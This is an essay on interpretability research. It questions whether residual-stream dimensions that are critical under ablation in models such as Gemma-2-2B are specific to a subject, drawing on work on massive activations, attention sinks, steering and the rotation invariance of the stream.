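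Sinks can form without large massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, changed how their models normalise the stream and found that massive activations can shrink while sinks remain. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. This is consistent with the Llama-2 results, because removing massive activations can break a model that was trained with them, even though a model trained without them can learn to work well.

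### Where the constant comes from

Oh and colleagues traced massive activations to the MLP of one early layer. They fed the model its opening marker, found the five neurons in that MLP with the largest values, and zeroed their incoming weights. In a second test, they instead zeroed the incoming weights of all the other neurons in that MLP. The table gives average accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Layer | Intact | Five neurons silenced | All others silenced |
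|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In the smallest and largest models, keeping only five neurons preserves most of the accuracy. On these tests, that MLP seems mainly to produce the constant. The 70-billion-parameter model needs some of the other neurons too.

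Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar origin in Qwen3-4B. At layer 7, the gains in the normalisation step before the MLP amplify the first token far more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies it much further. After that, the first token's vector is nearly the same for every input, and attention sinks appear in the next layer. Qwen3-4B doesn't add an opening marker, so the first token can be an ordinary word. Its vector is still nearly constant because the model largely overwrites that word.

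*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* covers Qwen-3-8B, one of the two models in which Roh and colleagues removed every dimension. In this model, the MLP of layer 7 adds the massive activations, and the MLPs of the last two layers, 35 and 36, cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. The affected dimensions take extreme values together and in nearly fixed proportions, because the same direction in the layer 7 MLP's input triggers all of them.

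That trigger may depend on a single dimension. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, studied the MLP that produces massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B. In one example, dimension 894 of the MLP's normalised input was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others. To test whether this dimension was responsible, they fed the MLP random vectors. The output had massive activations when they put the largest number in dimension 894, but not when they put it in dimension 0 or 1742.

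They also show that when the value *x* in one input dimension is very large, the MLP's output is approximately

$$y\approx x^2\,y^*$$

where $y^*$ is a vector that depends only on the weights. For dimension 894, $y^*$ is itself dominated by a few numbers, which become the massive activations. Doubling *x* roughly quadruples them. (They dispute part of the account in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which assumes that the MLP's nonlinear function hardly changes its input on these tokens. They found this approximately true in only one of six models.)

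In an ablation study, zeroing dimension 894 before this MLP would probably stop the constant from forming in other dimensions. The model might then collapse, and a search that removes one dimension at a time would rank 894 as critical, even though its importance would come from triggering the constant rather than from holding knowledge of a subject.

### Some models hardly notice

Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations ruins some models and barely affects others. They also tried setting these activations to their mean, using one mean for first tokens and another for all other tokens with massive activations. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

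| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to the mean was harmless in every model in the table, which strongly supports their being constants. But zeroing them was almost harmless in the last four models.

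Intervening only once may explain some of these exceptions. In Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations build up gradually over many layers, so later layers can add back some of what the intervention removes. In Llama-2-7B, a single layer produces nearly the whole value, so nothing replaces it. Zeroing the dimension at every layer, as Roh and colleagues did, would also prevent the gradual build-up and might do more damage in Phi-2 and OPT.

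Without the opening marker, Gemma-2-2B has no massive activations and its perplexity rises from 8.05 to 57.14. In Gemma-2-9B, leaving out the marker raises perplexity from 6.38 to 122.60, whereas zeroing the massive activations raises it only to 7.09. The larger model seems to depend on the marker in some way that zeroing these activations doesn't disturb.

### Models trained without massive activations

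If models use massive activations to create a constant, giving them another source of constants should make the activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding a trained key and value to each attention head of GPT-2. A key determines how much attention a token gets, and a value is the vector that the head copies from it. The added pair works like an extra token that is always present. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as one without the added pairs.

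This remedy doesn't always work. When Owen and colleagues used it in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, the largest activation rose slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512. Combining it with a method that rescales the weights during training reduced the largest activation to 158, and average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.0%. Replacing the normalisation layers with a function that squashes each number separately reduced the largest activation to 47, but average accuracy fell to 49.9%. Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens in all of these models, though less so without normalisation.

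Gated attention is a more recent approach. It multiplies the output of each head by a number between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the token's own vector. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the gate for head *h* as

$$g_h(x)=\sigma(xW_h)$$

where *x* is the normalised vector, $W_h$ is a trained set of weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so an ordinary head always has to copy something from somewhere. A gated head can add almost nothing by setting its gate close to zero, so it no longer needs a sink.

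*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with and without such gates. In the ordinary model, the MLP of layer 6 produces massive activations that stay in the stream, while in the gated model activations start fairly small and grow gradually with depth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a review of this and other work, reports that a separate gate for each head lowered the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared one gate, activations also shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. The review cautions that these results may not carry over to the larger systems now in use, because the tested model has 15 billion parameters and the evidence covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Attention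 Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gating strongly suppresses massive activations in two much smaller models, Pythia-410M and Qwen-1B.

If removing single dimensions did far less damage in a gated model than in an otherwise identical ordinary one, constants would probably explain most of the damage in the ordinary model. If some dimensions were just as critical in the gated model, something else would have to explain their importance.

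### What the domain tests leave undecided

Roh and colleagues zeroed each dimension for every token, including the first, and reported no results for mean ablation. The accuracy drops they measured could therefore come from losing information, losing a constant the model relies on, or both.

Dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B-IT shows the problem well. Roh and colleagues interpret it as a marker of the subject, because it has high values on words such as "biology" and "mathematics". Its average across the layers is about 147 on each of these words, but it is also 118 on "questions", which appears in the instructions of every prompt. So zeroing the dimension removes three things:

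- the constant of about 2,044 on the opening marker
- a value of roughly 100 that most other tokens seem to share
- a difference of a few tens between subject words and ordinary ones

Only the last of these could carry information about the subject. If the only other huge value on the opening marker is 932, in dimension 535, then zeroing dimension 334 makes every other normalised value there about 2.4 times larger and leaves 535 as the largest dimension.

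Owen and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B make it plausible that removing dimension 334 lowers accuracy by disturbing a constant. The dimension probably held one of the massive activations they zeroed, and replacing those activations with their means did no harm. But they measured perplexity on ordinary text in the model without instruction tuning, so the result may not hold for exam questions. They also altered only the massive activations, so mean ablation of dimension 334 on the remaining tokens might still lower accuracy.

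The evidence that removal disturbs a constant seems stronger in Qwen-3-8B. Removing one dimension lowers the model's average accuracy below chance, which looks more like a general breakdown than a gap in its knowledge. Two dimensions do far more damage than the rest when removed, which would make sense if they hold the model's massive activations. A disturbed constant explains less well the effect of removing a dimension such as 2106 in Gemma, which is high on "ATP" and "phosphorylation" and doesn't have its highest values on the opening marker.

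A loss of ability in one subject doesn't rule out a disturbed constant as the cause. *Less is MoE* (2026) describes zeroing twelve of about 1.35 million MLP neurons, chosen with a score calculated on maths problems. The model then got only 0.8% of the GSM8K problems right, all by coincidence. The paper traces the failure to changes in attention. The experiment zeroed neurons rather than residual-stream dimensions, but it shows that zeroing a few values can destroy performance in maths without necessarily deleting mathematical facts.

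### An experiment that would settle it

One could run the same exam questions under five conditions and compare the accuracy drops:

| Change to the dimension | If it carries information about the subject | If the model needs its constant |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on every token | Large drop | Large drop |
| Zero on the first token only | Little or no drop | Large drop, if the constant is there |
| Zero on every token except the first | Large drop | Little drop, unless other tokens hold a constant too |
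| Mean over all subjects | Large drop | Little or no drop |
| Mean over a different subject | Large drop | Little or no drop |

The means should come from separate questions, with one mean for each layer and token position. A single mean over all positions would remove the constant on the first token and turn off a switch like dimension 894 in Llama-3.2-1B.

The choice of subjects to average over matters too. Suppose a dimension is usually 110 in biology questions and 90 in maths questions. Replacing it with the biology mean in a biology question would leave it at about 110, so the signal for biology would survive and the test wouldn't show whether the model needs it. Using the mean over both subjects, 100, would remove the signal, while using the maths mean would replace it with a false signal for maths.

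If zeroing a dimension does damage but mean ablation doesn't, a further test could show whether the damage occurs because normalisation enlarges the other values. Setting the dimension's gain to zero in every normalisation step hides it from the sublayers without enlarging the other values. If the model still fails, the sublayers need the constant itself. If it recovers, the enlargement caused the damage.

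Testing the 100 highest-scoring dimensions in each subject under all five conditions would require about 1.4 million answers, or four hours at 100 prompts per second. Testing dimension 334 alone would take less than three minutes.

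## Are the critical dimensions specific to a domain?

Suppose that zeroing dimension A lowers a model's biology score by 10 points and leaves its maths score unchanged. A may be specific to biology, or biology questions may be easier to disrupt. To rule out the second explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, a pattern that neuropsychologists use to study brain injuries. Here, that would mean finding another dimension, B, whose removal lowers the maths score and leaves the biology score unchanged.

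The table gives made-up accuracy drops for two cases. In both, removing A harms only biology.

| Dimension removed | Double dissociation: biology | Double dissociation: maths | One-way dissociation: biology | One-way dissociation: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen for biology | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, chosen for maths | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

In the one-way case, even the dimension chosen for maths does more damage in biology.

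One-way dissociations can also come from the format of the tests. In *Less is MoE*, removing the twelve MLP neurons that the model needed for GSM8K maths problems lowered its average on multiple-choice knowledge tests only from 59.8% to 56.7%, but lowered its coding score from 28.6% to 10.7%. Removing them also cut attention to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers. The paper's explanation is that the model needs this attention to write a long solution but mostly doesn't need it to pick a letter, which would mean that the neurons matter for long answers rather than for maths in particular.

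Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the full two-way test on MLP neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they used gradients to estimate which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' activations while the model did each of the other tasks.

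| Neurons chosen for a task in | Accuracy drop on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (maths, logic and code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Ablating a domain's own neurons also reduced performance on that domain's tasks far more than ablating another domain's neurons did. Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results.

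Their way of choosing neurons probably helped them find specificity. They compared pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each neuron by the difference between its activations on the two. A neuron that is constant, or that responds only to the format, has the same activation on both and scores zero. Roh and colleagues' magnitude score doesn't include this subtraction. The subjects Roh and colleagues compared are also much closer to each other than language and arithmetic are, so specificity should be harder to find.

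### Which words the dimensions respond to

Roh and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that Gemma-2-2B-IT's dimensions specialise. The first is that some dimensions take extreme values more often in one subject, such as dimension 682 in biology and dimension 1046 in maths. The second is the words that activate each dimension most strongly. For each dimension, they collected the 100 tokens with the highest activations in a subject's questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sort them into categories.

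| Dimension | High school biology | High school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 334 | 84% biology terms | 53% maths terms, 43% general words |
| 1046 | 44% general words | 34% numbers, 19% variables |
| 2106 | 73% biology terms, 19% general words | 54% general words |

Dimension 2106 picks out words such as "mitochondria" in biology but shows no clear pattern in maths, while 1046 picks out numbers and symbols in maths but not in biology. Dimension 334 instead picks out words related to whatever the topic is, including chemistry (64% of its top tokens) and computer science (44%), so at best it marks topics in general.

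These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because biology questions are full of biology terms and even 100 random tokens would include some. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to prefer the subject's own categories whenever a token was relevant, which raises the percentages. But neither problem can fully explain the results, because other dimensions have their highest values on different kinds of tokens in the same questions. For dimension 1068, for example, these are words such as "the" and "is".

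A more serious problem is that "highest" here means most positive. On a question about the area of a triangle, dimension 1046 has its highest value, averaged over the layers, on a digit 2, where it is 0.4. Every other token averages below zero, and all but ten are at −6.3 or below. Digits stand out because their values are close to zero. The dimension ranks eighth in maths by magnitude, so its score must come mainly from tokens where it is far below zero.

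Zeroing dimension 1046 would therefore change the activations at the digits in this question very little, on average, and those at the ordinary words much more. An average near zero could still come from larger positive and negative values that cancel out across layers. If the model then did worse at maths, lost information about numbers would not be the obvious explanation.

The dimensions also differ between subjects only in degree. Dimension 2106 has a standard deviation of 9.0 in biology, 7.5 in computer science and 5.8 in maths. For dimension 1046, the standard deviation is 9.6 in maths, 8.6 in computer science and 7.7 in biology.

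### Removing another subject's dimension

Roh and colleagues tested whether the model needs a dimension more in one subject than in another. They removed a dimension that ranked highly by magnitude in the subject being tested, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the dimension with the same rank in another subject, chosen at random. The table gives the average drops for Gemma.

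| Rank | Subject's own dimension | Another subject's dimension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 | 1.86 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 1.89 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| 15 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

The damage is greater at every rank when the dimension is the subject's own. This is the paper's best evidence for specificity, although the differences are small. With 57 subjects and 50 questions each, the difference is about 42 questions out of 2,850 at rank 5 and about 12 at rank 15. The table has no error bars.

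The first row of this table lists the drop of 5.23 points at rank 3, but the paper's main table of removals by magnitude lists it at rank 2. A labelling error seems more likely than two ranks having the same average by coincidence. If only one column has the wrong label, the first row compares one subject's second-ranked dimension with another's third-ranked, which would probably exaggerate the difference.

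The table leaves out rank 1, where removing the dimension causes the largest drop (11.40 points on average). Dimension 334 ranks first in biology, maths, chemistry and computer science, so swapping the top dimension between any two of these subjects would change nothing. The largest drop is therefore little evidence of whether the critical dimensions are specific to a domain.

A positive average difference also doesn't establish a double dissociation. In the made-up one-way case, removing a subject's own dimension lowers the score by 7 points on average and removing the other subject's lowers it by 3, even though B does more damage in biology than in maths. Ruling this out requires the results for each pair of subjects.

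The size of the change caused by zeroing a dimension may matter too. A dimension that ranks seventh in biology might rank thirtieth in maths because its values are smaller there. Zeroing it on maths questions would then disturb the model less than zeroing the seventh-ranked maths dimension. This could explain part of the difference in damage, and a control that matched the size of the change on the same questions would remove this effect.

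### Two subjects with nearly the same list

The ten dimensions with the highest magnitude scores are mostly the same in biology and maths:

| Rank | High school biology | High school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 334 |
| 2 | 1393 | 1393 |
| 3 | 1645 | 1645 |
| 4 | 1068 | 1068 |
| 5 | 1570 | 535 |
| 6 | 535 | **987** |
| 7 | **2106** | 1570 |
| 8 | 1807 | **1046** |
| 9 | 1824 | 1824 |
| 10 | **682** | 1807 |

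The two lists share eight of their ten dimensions, and the four in bold appear in only one list. Two lists of ten dimensions drawn at random from 2,304 would share 0.04 dimensions on average.

This overlap makes the result at rank 3 puzzling. Dimension 1645 ranks third for both biology and maths, so swapping one subject's third-ranked dimension for the other's would not change the damage. The average difference of 3.37 points must come from subjects whose lists are less alike, unless the control skipped shared dimensions.

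Even the four unshared dimensions aren't exclusive to one subject. Dimension 987 takes extreme values more often in maths than in biology, but it also ranks eighth in chemistry, where 41% of its top tokens are chemistry terms.

Several of the shared dimensions seem to respond to the format of the test. Dimension 1645 is highest on words such as "Answer", "questions" and "must", and Roh and colleagues interpret it as tracking the structure of the task. Dimension 1807 is high on "Answer", "answers" and line breaks in both biology and maths. In computer science, only 27% of its top tokens are computer science terms and 33% are punctuation, although they present it as a computer science dimension. Without these dimensions, a model might do badly in any subject because it no longer responds properly to multiple-choice questions.

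Something similar may happen in Qwen-3-8B. After the most damaging removal in each subject, it answers only 21.97% of questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may sometimes fail to give a usable answer. Removing the dimension with the second-largest activations, which Roh and colleagues chose using other questions, lowers accuracy to 23.39%. Both figures are averages over 57 subjects as different as law and physics. Unless each subject has its own vital dimension, a fall to about chance across so many subjects suggests a general failure. One could test this by counting how often Qwen still answers with a letter, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the four letters.

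Another problem is that each prompt names its subject in the first sentence. A dimension that responds to the word "biology" will differ between biology and maths prompts even if the model handles the questions in the same way. Removing the subject name would help, as would putting "high school mathematics" above biology questions to see which dimensions respond to the label and which respond to the content.

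Keng and Sun controlled for format by scoring attention heads and MLPs on three tasks with the same A-or-B format: recognising medical jargon, recognising materials science jargon, and answering ordinary yes-or-no reading questions. Nine components ranked in the top 50 for both kinds of jargon but not for the reading questions. The best of them, an attention head, was right 76.9% of the time on materials science and 56.2% on medicine, but only 50.5% on the reading questions. The medical result is weak, though the whole model scored only 58.8%. These components seem to respond to technical vocabulary in general. Dimension 2106 might do the same, so testing it only on biology and maths could make it look more specialised than it is.

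A direct test would remove dimensions 2106 and 1046 one at a time, test the model on biology and maths questions that don't name the subject, and compare the four accuracy drops. Fifty questions per subject would be far too few. Suppose removing 2106 lowers accuracy by 3 points in biology and not at all in maths, and 5% of the answers change in each subject. With 50 questions per subject, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. Researchers would need about 870 questions per subject to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, and could get closer to that number by pooling related subjects.

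### Adding to selected dimensions

Roh and colleagues also tried the converse of ablation, which is to push the important dimensions in a helpful direction. Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They built the vector *v* for each subject by averaging the activations on questions that Gemma answered correctly and subtracting the average for questions it got wrong. They then applied it only to selected dimensions:

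$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m\odot v)$$

Here *α* is the strength, and *m* is a list with a 1 for each selected dimension and a 0 for the rest. ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position. If *v* is (3, −1, 2), *α* is 0.5 and *m* selects only the first dimension, steering adds (1.5, 0, 0).

The table shows how much steering raised Gemma-2-2B-IT's accuracy, averaged over the 57 subjects.

| Dimensions steered | Average gain (points) |
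|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 1.51 |
| 100 with the highest magnitude scores | 1.47 |
| 200 | 1.61 |
| 300 | 1.86 |
| 400 | 1.86 |
| 500 | 2.07 |
| Best of these five numbers for each subject | 3.09 |

The headline comparison of 3.09 points against 1.51 is biased towards the selected dimensions. For each subject, Roh and colleagues tried 50 settings with selected dimensions (ten strengths for each of the five numbers of dimensions), but only ten settings with all the dimensions. In both cases, they reported the best result on the same 50 questions they had used to compare the settings.

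Trying more settings raises the best score even if steering does nothing useful. Suppose that each setting has a one in eight chance of gaining one answer, a one in eight chance of losing one, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. The chance that at least one of ten settings gains an answer is

$$1-\left(\tfrac78\right)^{10}\approx 74\%$$

At 2 points per answer, the best of ten settings would gain about 1.5 points on average. With 50 settings, at least one would almost certainly gain an answer, raising the average gain to 2.0 points. Real settings aren't independent, and some are harmful. Steering all the dimensions lowered the formal logic score by 8 points even at the best strength. But the example shows that useless steering could produce gains of about the reported size.

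Fixing the number of dimensions gives each method ten settings, which makes the comparison much fairer. The advantage of selecting dimensions then shrinks from 1.58 points to between −0.04 and 0.56, and 0.56 points is only about 16 questions out of 2,850. With 100 dimensions, selective steering did better than steering every dimension in 20 subjects, worse in 16 and equally well in 21. In Roh and colleagues' tuned results for four other models, selective steering gained between 1.40 and 4.63 points and steering every dimension gained between −0.14 and 2.70, but selective steering again had more settings to choose from.

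Showing that the dimensions are specific to a subject would require steering the model on biology with the dimensions chosen for maths and finding a smaller gain. Even a reliable gain from selection wouldn't be enough, because selection might help for a simpler reason. The vector comes from only 50 questions, so many of its entries are mostly noise, and leaving some out could improve it. Roh and colleagues also report that selected dimensions can influence whether a model refuses harmful requests, which would make them useful for control without tying them to a subject.

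### Information the model may not use

A single dimension can hold enough information to do a task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five GLUE tasks that each have two possible answers. They then predicted the answer using only the dimension with the highest variance in the model's sentence vectors. Their rule gives one answer if the activation is above a threshold and the other if it is below. They used training examples to choose the threshold and which answer goes with each side.

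| Model | Average accuracy, whole model (%) | Average accuracy, one dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 |

On average, a single dimension does almost as well as the whole of GPT-2, but results vary widely between tasks. In Pythia-410M, one dimension matches the whole model on QNLI (91.41%) but gets only 47.66% on RTE, which is worse than guessing.

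Rudman and colleagues found that the same few outlier dimensions tend to reappear whatever task they fine-tune a model on. In GPT-2, the three largest outliers before fine-tuning were still the three largest afterwards. Fine-tuning seems to reuse an existing dimension for whichever task the model is learning, so the "task-specific knowledge" in the paper's title doesn't mean that each task has its own dimension.

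The threshold rule is a simple probe. It shows that someone can read the answer from a dimension, but the model might not use that dimension. Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 are both +1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the model's output depends only on dimension 2. A threshold on dimension 1 would classify every review correctly, but zeroing dimension 1 would not change the model's output.

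Duplication of this kind is likely in a fine-tuned model, because training rewards the model for separating the two answers. In BERT, the dimension with the highest variance does poorly on QNLI, but the one with the fifth-highest variance comes within 0.56% of the whole model's accuracy. Rudman and colleagues found several dimensions that can each do the task alone, so the model can't depend entirely on every one of them. They did not remove any dimensions, so their results don't show which ones the models use.

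A dimension can also be necessary without carrying information about the answer. For example, one might hold a constant that keeps attention stable. No threshold on that constant would predict the answer, but removing it could ruin the model. To call a dimension specific to biology, researchers would need to show both that it carries information about biology and that the model uses that information.

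### Dimensions for languages

Languages make a better test case than school subjects because it is easy to check which language a model is writing in. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) looks for residual-stream dimensions that control the output language. One version of its method averages the model's activations on 50 sentences in one language, such as Japanese, at a middle layer and at the last layer. It then labels the 400 dimensions that change most between the two layers, about 10% of the stream in Llama-2-7B, as the Japanese dimensions.

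The researchers then gave the model English sentences and asked it to translate them into "a target language" without naming one. At a single layer, they overwrote the 400 dimensions with scaled copies of their Japanese averages:

$$h'_i=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mu_i & \text{if } i \text{ is one of the 400 dimensions}\\ h_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of dimension *i* at the last layer. With this method, Llama-2-7B wrote in the intended language 91.1% of the time across five languages, compared with 72.3% for the better of two earlier methods that alter MLP neurons. Its successful translations were somewhat worse than those from the better earlier method, scoring 18.3 against 21.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The researchers chose the layer and strength by trying many combinations, so the results show the method near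 its best.

These dimensions are not exclusive to one language. In Llama-2-7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400, and French and Spanish share 152. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39. Even French and Japanese, the pair with the least overlap, share 88. (The paper's text gives 98 for this pair, and 100 instead of 105 for French and Chinese.)

Two languages can share a critical dimension but use it differently. A dimension that is usually +3 in Chinese and −3 in Japanese would be on both languages' lists of critical dimensions, and its value would distinguish them even though the dimension isn't specific to either. A subject marker such as dimension 334 might work similarly if the model uses its small differences between subjects.

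Overwriting dimensions with new values shows that they can change the output language, but not that the model normally needs them or that removing the Japanese set would leave French intact. The intervention also lowers performance. When the researchers used it to make Llama-2-7B answer English reading questions in other languages, its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) averaged 20.5, compared with 51.1 for the unmodified model answering in English. Some of that gap arises because the steered model has to translate its answer as well as find it.

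Removal experiments have mostly used directions or weights instead of single dimensions. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found directions in two small models that separate pairs of languages. Pushing activations along these directions switched the output language, while random pushes of the same size had almost no effect. But removing a direction made the model return to English regardless of the prompt's language. The direction might carry a signal to leave the default language. If so, removing it doesn't erase the model's ability to write in a particular language.

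*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) distinguishes shared from specialised parts more clearly, though it studies weights rather than dimensions. Zeroing weights that mattered for all three languages tested raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language did more selective damage. Gemma's dimensions could divide in the same way, with a shared core that includes 334 and 1645 and a few dimensions that are more specialised, such as 2106.

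*LangFIR* (2026) comes closest to showing a double dissociation. It uses sparse autoencoders to find directions for each language in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top two directions for a language substantially raised the model's cross-entropy on text in that language, with a negligible effect on the others. Differences in how fragile the languages are can't easily explain this pattern, because it held across target languages. English was the exception, and removing its directions made almost no difference in most layers.

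An ablation that selectively raises cross-entropy may not affect performance on other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing language-specific features in Llama-3.2-1B affected perplexity but did not reliably affect accuracy in the matching language on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Features can also represent a language without controlling whether the model responds in it. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), replacing the last token's activations with those from a prompt that leads to English output, or with an average of such activations, made 76% to 97% of outputs English. Changing only the features linked to the language left the figure at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention.

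## Is a single coordinate the right thing to remove?

Roh and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, which treats the model's coordinates as the natural units. But one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights without changing any of the model's answers. A direction that was critical before the rotation is still critical afterwards, but it may no longer line up with a single dimension. Only experiments can show whether the critical directions in a trained model line up with its dimensions.

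### How to rotate a model without changing its answers

The rotation takes five steps:

1. RMSNorm multiplies dimension *i* by its gain $\gamma_i$ before the sublayer's input matrix reads it. Multiply row *i* of the input matrix by $\gamma_i$ instead, and set the gain to 1.
2. Choose a rotation matrix *Q* and multiply the embedding by it, so that each token starts as $hQ$ instead of $h$.
3. Multiply every sublayer's output matrix by *Q*, so that everything the sublayers add to the stream has the same rotation.
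4. Leave RMSNorm alone. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the divisor is the same as before.
5. Multiply every input matrix, and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary, by $Q^\top$, which reverses the rotation.

Each sublayer then computes with exactly the same numbers as in the original model:

$$(hQ)(Q^\top W_{\text{in}})=hW_{\text{in}}$$

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two networks are equivalent, so their outputs can differ only through rounding errors. LayerNorm needs one more step because it also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The paper moves this subtraction into the preceding output matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

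Gemma 2 applies a second normalisation to each sublayer's output, and there is no matrix between that normalisation's gains and the stream to absorb them. A rotated copy of the model would therefore need an extra matrix there, but it would still give the same answers.

The argument applies only to the residual stream. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) reorders the neurons instead of rotating them.

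### A 45-degree example

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, a token's vector is (10, 2), and the next sublayer reads only dimension 1. Its input weights are (1, 0), so it reads 10. (Normalisation would divide by 7.2 both before and after the rotation, so the example leaves it out.)

Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns (10, 2) into (5.66, 8.49) and the input weights into (0.71, 0.71). The sublayer still reads 0.71 × 5.66 + 0.71 × 8.49 = 10. The table shows what it reads after each removal.

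| Removed | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Dimension 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Dimension 2 | 10 | 4 |
| The direction that the sublayer reads | 0 | 0 |

If the model answers correctly whenever the sublayer reads at least 3, dimension 1 is critical in the original but neither dimension is critical in the rotated copy, even though the two models give the same answer to every question. Both models have a critical direction, which is (1, 0) in the original and (0.71, 0.71) in the copy.

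*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the activations of real models so that they can be stored in 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so without the rotation a few huge activations would leave hardly any precision for the rest. The rotation gives every old dimension a weight of the same size, $1/\sqrt d$, in every new one. In Llama-2-7B, it would spread the massive activations of about 2,557 and −1,507 over all 4,096 dimensions, adding about 64 in magnitude to half of them and about 16 to the other half. In the example the paper plots, the rotated activations have no outliers. With weights and activations in 4 bits, Llama-2-70B's perplexity rises by at most 0.47.

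### Why the trained axes may still be special

The axes of a trained model aren't necessarily arbitrary, even though rotating the model leaves its outputs unchanged. Rotation changes how the stream's values are distributed over the dimensions, and in ordinary models a few dimensions hold extreme values. Some of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions may well be among the most damaging directions to remove.

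One could test this by applying a random rotation to Gemma and repeating the search. Zeroing dimension *j* of the rotated copy is the same as removing one random direction from the original. A random direction typically has a weight of about 1/48 on dimension 334, so that dimension's value of 2,044 at the opening marker would contribute about 43 to the value along the random direction. If the largest accuracy drops disappeared, the trained axes would be special. If the drops stayed as large, the effects found in the original search would not be specific to single dimensions.

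### Most directions are expendable

SliceGPT uses the rotation to shrink models. At each block, it finds the directions along which the stream's values are smallest on sample text, rotates the stream so that each of these directions lines up with a single dimension, and deletes those dimensions. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Intact | 10% deleted | 25% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
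| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 7.24 | 8.12 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.60 | 5.05 |
| OPT-66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.68 | 9.85 |

Llama-2-7B still works after SliceGPT removes about a thousand directions at every block, although zeroing a handful of the model's massive activations ruins it. SliceGPT keeps the directions that hold these activations because they are the largest. By contrast, SliceGPT reports that deleting just a few of the weight-matrix rows or columns with the smallest norms raised perplexity into the thousands.

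Size is an imperfect guide for directions too. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, add a measure of how sensitive the output is to each direction. If *u* is a direction of length 1, they score its removal as

$$(u^\top C u)(u^\top H u)$$

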